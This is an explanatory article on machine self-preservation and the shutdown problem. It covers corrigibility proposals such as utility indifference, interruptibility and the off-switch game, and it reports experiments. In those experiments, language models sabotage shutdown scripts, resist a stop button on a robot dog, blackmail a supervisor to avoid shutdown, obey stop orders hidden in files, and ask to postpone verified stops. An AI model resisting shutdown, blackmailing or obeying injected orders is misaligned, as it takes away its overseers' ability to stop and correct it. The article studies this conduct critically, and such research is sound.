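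Robots don't have random desires, though. Engineers usually choose rewards that add up over time, such as one point per parcel, so a robot does better the longer it runs. Gallow's result therefore counts against the claim that *any* intelligent machine would try to survive, but applies less to the robots that people are likely to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) looks at power more generally. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this probably doesn't predict much, because one can't always tell which option gives a machine more power without knowing its goals.

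Others think that a machine will try to survive only if people build or train it to. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce one. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a robot to fear death, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot feels nothing and avoids being unplugged only because it calculates that it would then play less chess. Still, somebody has to build a machine that makes such calculations, so the behaviour depends on design. Omohundro's position allows for this, since *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the drives as tendencies that a machine acts on "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

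Designers could penalize the robot for driving out of range to avoid a stop order. With a penalty of 0.5, the detour would score 0.48 and the robot would stay in range. But the penalty covers only the trick the designers thought of. A robot could also park where the operator can't see it, or start its round when nobody is on duty. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that remove the incentive to avoid being stopped.

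### Compensating a robot for being switched off

Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) called a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates with people who want to correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions. The machine must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

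One proposal they examined is utility indifference, which compensates the machine for being switched off. Let $U_N$ be its score if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ its score if somebody does. The designers add a payment after a press:

$$c = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}]$$

The delivery robot scores 1 if it keeps running and 0 if its operator switches it off, so $c$ is 1. Its expected score is now 1 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it takes the detour, so it has no reason to avoid the order.

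The reward for being switched off has to fall within a certain range. If it is below 0.8, the robot still gains by taking the detour. If it is above about 1.02, and the robot can get itself switched off at a loss of 0.02, it will do that instead of working. The less the robot loses by influencing the switch, the narrower this range becomes, and if it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 1 works.

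Recalculating the payment from the formula keeps it accurate but can give the robot a reason to provoke its operator into pressing the button. With the payment included, the robot's expected score always equals its average score in the rounds where nobody presses the button. If 20% of its rounds fail, its expected score is 0.8. But if it can get somebody to switch it off whenever a round is going badly, only successful rounds remain in the average and its expected score rises to 1.

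An indifferent robot also has no reason to keep its off switch working. If the wire to the switch breaks and repairing it would lower the robot's score by 0.02, the robot scores 1 without the repair and 0.98 with it, so it fails the condition about repairing safety measures. It might also hand part of its work to another program that has no off switch, if doing so raises its score. *Human Control* (2023) guards against this by formally defining shutdown to require that any such programs stop too. Soares and colleagues recognised that indifference didn't meet all their conditions and left the problem open.

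### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without planning to. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, people switch it off and bring it in, which can teach it to stay inside and sort boxes.

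Suppose a robot earns 10 for finishing a job outside and 6 for a job inside, but rain makes its owners interrupt half of the outside jobs before they earn anything. If the robot averages its experience, these interruptions lead it to value outside jobs at 5, so it stays inside. Its owners wanted it to work outside in dry weather.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as an action that people temporarily force on the robot, so that it doesn't count as evidence about the job. Some learning algorithms already do roughly this. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of going outside from the best action available there, which is to finish the job. That estimate stays at 10 even when people force the robot to do something else. A related algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the action the robot actually took, so interruptions lower its estimate, but Orseau and Armstrong show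 how to modify it to prevent this.

Their guarantee applies in the long run, to a robot that keeps exploring and isn't interrupted too often to learn the task. It stops the robot from learning to avoid interruptions as a side effect, which is a narrower aim than corrigibility. A robot that builds a model of its surroundings and plans ahead may still work out that an operator with a remote control lowers its score. As with utility indifference, a robot that ignores interruptions when it learns has no reason to keep its off switch working.

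### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) tried to give a robot a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their off-switch game, the robot wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If it acts at once, it expects

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

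and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. It can also propose the action and let the human switch it off. A human who always knows which case is real allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so the robot expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is best because the human's decision gives the robot information that it lacks.

Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$ in either case, the robot gets the good action less often and sometimes gets the bad one:

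$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

Deferring then beats acting at once only while $e$ is below 40%. This limit depends on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, it should defer only if the human's error rate $e$ is less than $1-p$, the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95% sure that the action is good therefore overrides any human who errs more than 5% of the time.

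The robot decides based on its own estimate, which may be too high. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 but the robot believes it is 0.95, and the human errs 10% of the time. Deferring would yield 5 on average, but the robot acts at once and averages 2. The incentive to defer disappears when the robot is badly wrong and doesn't know it, which is when people most need the switch.

The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human's wishes. A robot that earns a fixed point per delivery is certain of its goal, so it learns nothing useful from a veto. The game doesn't help when there is no time to ask, either. A car that has to brake within a second can't wait for an answer, so its designers have to decide in advance which actions it may take on its own.

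### Agents that don't care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved a more general result about why such designs are difficult. He assumes that a machine's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans ahead, and that it is indifferent to tampering with its shutdown button in itself. Such a machine will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two, which is why the reward for being switched off has to be so exact.

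Thorstad argues that a machine that cares about people's wishes could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose finishing a job is worth 1 and an accident is worth −20. If a robot estimates the chance of an accident at 0.1%, the expected value of continuing is about 0.98. If an urgent order to stop raises that estimate to 10%, the expected value falls to −1.1 and the robot should switch off. This reasoning works for a robot that already cares about accidents and trusts its operator, but training a robot to do both reliably is a large part of the original problem.

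Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers delivering ten parcels in an hour to delivering five in an hour, but has no preference between an hour's work and two hours' work. The delivery robot would then judge the detour separately for rounds that it finishes and rounds that its operator cuts short. The detour lowers its score from 1 to 0.98 in the first case and from 0 to −0.02 in the second, so the robot doesn't take it. If the detour didn't lower the score, the robot would have no preference either way and might drive out of range by chance.

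Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind on small grids, where they collected coins and could press a button to change how long a run lasted. The training reward shrank when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to choose almost evenly between long and short runs and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad objects that the performance measure used by Cullen and colleagues hides a large loss. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two, an agent that chooses evenly between them averages 1.5 coins, while a conventional agent always takes the long run and gets two. If the long run yielded 100 coins, the averages would be 50.5 and 100, but both agents would still get the top score. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or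 not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

A flat battery or a fall down the stairs also ends a physical robot's run early. If the robot treats these like any other short run, it has no reason to give up 0.02 to recharge or go round the staircase. The designers would need its software to distinguish a switch-off that somebody ordered from a breakdown, and to be neutral only about the switch-off.

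### Who answers for the robot

Another argument against self-preservation starts from ownership. In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funding body, published five principles for robotics that a group of researchers had drafted. The principles describe robots as tools and products, and state that people, not robots, are responsible. They also require that it be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Murphy and Woods had objected to Asimov's laws on similar grounds.

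If a robot ignores a stop order and injures somebody, its owner or manufacturer still has to answer for it. A robot with its own survival as a goal would leave them responsible for a machine they couldn't reliably stop. That gives them a strong practical reason not to build one, though assigning responsibility doesn't by itself prevent a robot from ignoring a stop order.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped to draft the principles, goes further in the provocatively titled *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argues that people own robots and decide their goals, so people shouldn't build robots to which they would owe anything. She has suggested backing up a robot's software elsewhere, so that nobody needs to hesitate before leaving the robot in a burning house. This is nearly the opposite of Man and Damasio's proposal to give machines something to lose. Bryson's view is more convincing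 for a warehouse robot, whose owner can insure the hardware.

None of this rules out self-protection, which an owner may reasonably want. Fisher argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that even self-preservation need not endanger people if engineers design it properly. That is probably true of a robot whose protective behaviour always gives way to a stop order, but such a robot has self-protection in the sense used here, not self-preservation.

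### When a damage penalty becomes a reason to stay on

Omohundro's argument applies to software that can predict a switch-off, compare its scores with and without the switch-off, and act to make it more or less likely. Most fault-tolerant equipment can do none of these. A watchdog timer or a second steering motor, for example, has no score that a switch-off could lower. Cassini's command-loss timer even helped operators regain control of the spacecraft. The argument therefore gives no reason to leave out spare parts, fault detection or safe modes.

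Controllers that learn from rewards need more care. Engineers often train walking robots in simulated runs that end when the robot falls, so a robot that falls loses all the reward it could still have earned. If an operator's stop ends the run in the same way, training will also favour any behaviour that makes stops less likely. A controller that only moves the joints has little influence over stops, but one that also chooses routes could learn to stay away from the operator.

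Penalising a robot for damage gives it a reason to prevent its own shutdown if shutdown can damage it. Cutting the power to a humanoid, for example, can make it fall. If an emergency stop has a 50% chance of causing a $5,000 repair, a robot that minimises its repair bill would save $2,500 on average by preventing the stop. A health monitor can create the same incentive by mistake. If it rates each joint by how well the joint responds to commands, it will rate every joint of a switched-off robot as dead, so a penalty for poor joint health will also penalise being switched off.

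A robot can also have an incentive to shut down. If it is penalized for damage but not rewarded for work, it does best by switching itself off, since a robot that never moves rarely breaks anything. Designers usually prevent this by rewarding work, which gives the robot a reason to keep running.

Leaving the damage from ordered stops out of the score would remove the robot's incentive to avoid them, but also its incentive to crouch before the power goes off or protect its head as it falls. It would be better to have the software that plans routes and tasks ignore this damage, and have a separate controller, trained only on what happens after the order, try to limit it. That controller should have no influence over whether the stop happens, and neither program should be able to disable the stop circuit or the timer that cuts the power.

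## Experiments on machines that object to or resist being switched off

A machine can stay on by interfering with its off switch or by persuading the person at the switch not to press it. A machine that persuades is much easier to build, since it may need only one recorded sentence.

### When a robot asks to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, tested a robot's objection to being switched off on 85 people, nearly all students. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their preferences. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's replies. A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot begged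 them not to and said it was scared of the dark that would follow.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said the choice had been theirs to make. A few were curious about what the robot would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong.

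People who did switch the robot off also took longer after the plea, 10.0 seconds on average compared with 4.7 without it. Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longer over a chatty, joking version of the robot than over a businesslike one. But after the plea, people took 14.4 seconds to switch off the businesslike robot and only 6.2 to switch off the chatty one. The researchers suggest that people needed time to make sense of a sudden show of fear from a machine that had shown no feelings. The times varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

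In an earlier experiment, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, 2007) told people that switching off a cat-like robot would erase its memory and personality forever, then had them play a puzzle game with it. The robot begged to stay on, but all 38 people in the analysis used a dial to switch it off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 if it had been neither. These averages come from groups of only 8 and 11 people. Because every robot begged, the study can't show how much the begging mattered. Bartneck told Popular Science (*Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*) that people see robots as somewhat alive, and hesitate especially when a robot would lose its memory.

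Nobody refused in Bartneck's experiment, probably because Bartneck told people to switch the robot off, while Horstmann only gave people permission to do so. A clear order seems to overcome most people's reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe two experiments in which every participant followed orders to harm a robot, by giving it electric shocks of up to 450 volts in one and smashing it with a hammer in the other.

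Even so, designers shouldn't make a robot act afraid of its off switch. Most workplace robots resemble the businesslike Nao, for which the plea delayed switch-off by about ten seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel another ten metres. People would probably react faster in an obvious emergency, but there is no good reason to take the risk. A robot can usefully warn its operator that it will drop a heavy load if it loses power, but a display of fear gives no such information and amounts to resisting shutdown by playing on the operator's sympathy.

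### Simulated agents that can run out of energy

The researchers wrote Nao's plea, so it is not evidence of what the robot wanted. Experimenters have to give software a choice to find out whether it will act to keep itself running. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained their grid agents from scratch to be indifferent to how long they ran, but language models start with habits learned from human writing.

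In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models in a simulated world where agents use energy at every step and die when it runs out. The prompts included the rules, such as the option to kill another agent for its energy, but no instruction to survive.

In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still cost one unit per step, so neither could last much beyond 20 steps without the other's energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models each attacked in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence telling each model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

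These percentages and their reported spread are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect genuine survival instincts, since the attacks became rarer when the model was told it was in a game. It seems at least as likely that the model continues whatever story its instructions suggest, and instructions about dying agents that can "attack and kill" suggest a violent one.

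In another test, the models had orders to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. Four of the eight obeyed in only a third of trials, and three always obeyed. When the route was safe, seven always obeyed. GPT-4o often stopped at the edge of the poison or turned back, rather like Asimov's robot circling the selenium pool. But even the models that always obeyed got only about half as far as on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure, so turning back may have been sensible. Nobody ordered these agents to switch off, so the test measures self-protection and can't show whether they would resist a valid stop order.

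### Language models told they will be stopped

Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, tested stop orders more directly by giving language models a series of maths problems and warning them partway through that moving to the next one would trigger a shutdown. In its first test in 2025, with 100 runs per model, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 79 times, according to Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally*. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it seven times. The same instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's count from nine to zero.

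Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade then tested 13 models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% when told to put shutdown ahead of every other instruction.

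Researchers at Google DeepMind think unclear instructions explain much of this. A model that has orders both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown has to guess which order matters more. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
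| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. The 7% figure exaggerates the resistance because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. Many failures also came from a model that suspected a trick. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle came up in Gemini's written reasoning in 33% of the failures in the first condition and 89% of those in the second.

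This is strong evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't show how reliable clear wording is. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million stop orders. The researchers also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had responded least to clearer instructions.

TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that the models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. This is compatible with Google DeepMind's results, because its researchers added the threat of replacement only to instructions that already put shutdown first. They found that the threat didn't override a clear order, but they didn't test whether it matters when the order is unclear.

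Thorstad also describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic whose result is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Anthropic's model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. But the emails contained both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail, so blackmail was an obvious next step for a model continuing the story.

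### A stop button on a robot dog

Palisade Research later moved its test from text to a robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steered a real robot dog around a room using the dog's camera. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw somebody press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, telling the model to allow the shutdown made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

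Palisade calls the physical test a demo. It shows that the behaviour can occur on a real robot, but it is weak evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere. The result also depended on the model being able to influence what the button did. A robot dog with a stop circuit outside the model's control would have shut down regardless of what the model did.

### Stop orders that a model can verify

A model may also ignore a stop order because it doubts who sent it, so *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) let models check a digital signature. The study inserted a stop order at various points in records of computer tasks in progress and tested how seven recent models responded. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. In most failures, the model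 kept working or asked to postpone the stop. The study used a new kind of test rather than repeating Palisade's.

Biyani and colleagues also tried the orders without the signature check. In a third test, again without the check, they hid stop orders in files the models had to read, as an attacker might. A model should ignore those. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without check | Obeyed hidden orders |
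|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very obedient in the first two columns, but an attacker could easily stop it. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden orders, and it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones when it had no signature to check. Some of what looks like shutdown resistance may therefore be the same caution that makes a delivery robot ignore a thief. The signature check may not explain all of the improvement, because it came with a list of permitted responses, including one for stopping, and Google DeepMind's researchers had also found that telling a model exactly how to comply helped.

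Some models verified a shutdown order and still didn't stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, or a little under 1% of all the tests there. Kimi K3, for example, asked to postpone a verified shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In another 19% of the failures the researchers classified in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

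The wording of the order mattered here too. Models complied most often when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use their changes, even though this message didn't explicitly tell them to stop. In the developers' sessions, they failed to comply with it 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. This is what one would expect if the models usually keep going to finish the task, since cancelling it leaves nothing to finish.

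### Finishing a task and valuing survival

Most of these results are consistent with models resisting shutdown to finish their work. When Google DeepMind's researchers ordered the shutdown after the last problem, every model complied.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is reasoning just as Omohundro predicted. On this view, clear instructions outweigh that reasoning in one case but don't remove it, and nobody can write an instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that resisting because of a particular task is different from having a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment is no evidence of such a tendency.

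The experiments seem to support Omohundro's claim that a task can give software a reason to stay on, but provide little evidence that models value their own operation for its own sake. The distinction matters in practice because clear priorities can remove a conflict between two instructions, but a model that valued its own survival might resist being switched off even with no task left.

A University of California study described by Fortune (2026) fits the task explanation less well, because the models in it acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be a motive beyond finishing a task, though not one that requires a model to care about its own survival.

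Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises an essay by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who doubts that "survival" means the same thing for a model as for an animal. A rabbit has to keep rebuilding its own body to stay alive, including the gut lining that absorbs its food, whereas a model that blocks a shutdown just keeps running. This is a good reason not to treat a blocked shutdown as evidence of an animal's will to live, though it doesn't make the model any easier to stop.

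A better test for self-preservation would give a model no unfinished task and a clear, verified order to stop, then let it give something up to keep running. Google DeepMind's after-task condition came close, but it gave the model nothing to give up. If a model regularly made that sacrifice under many different wordings, a tendency to finish tasks could no longer explain its behavior.
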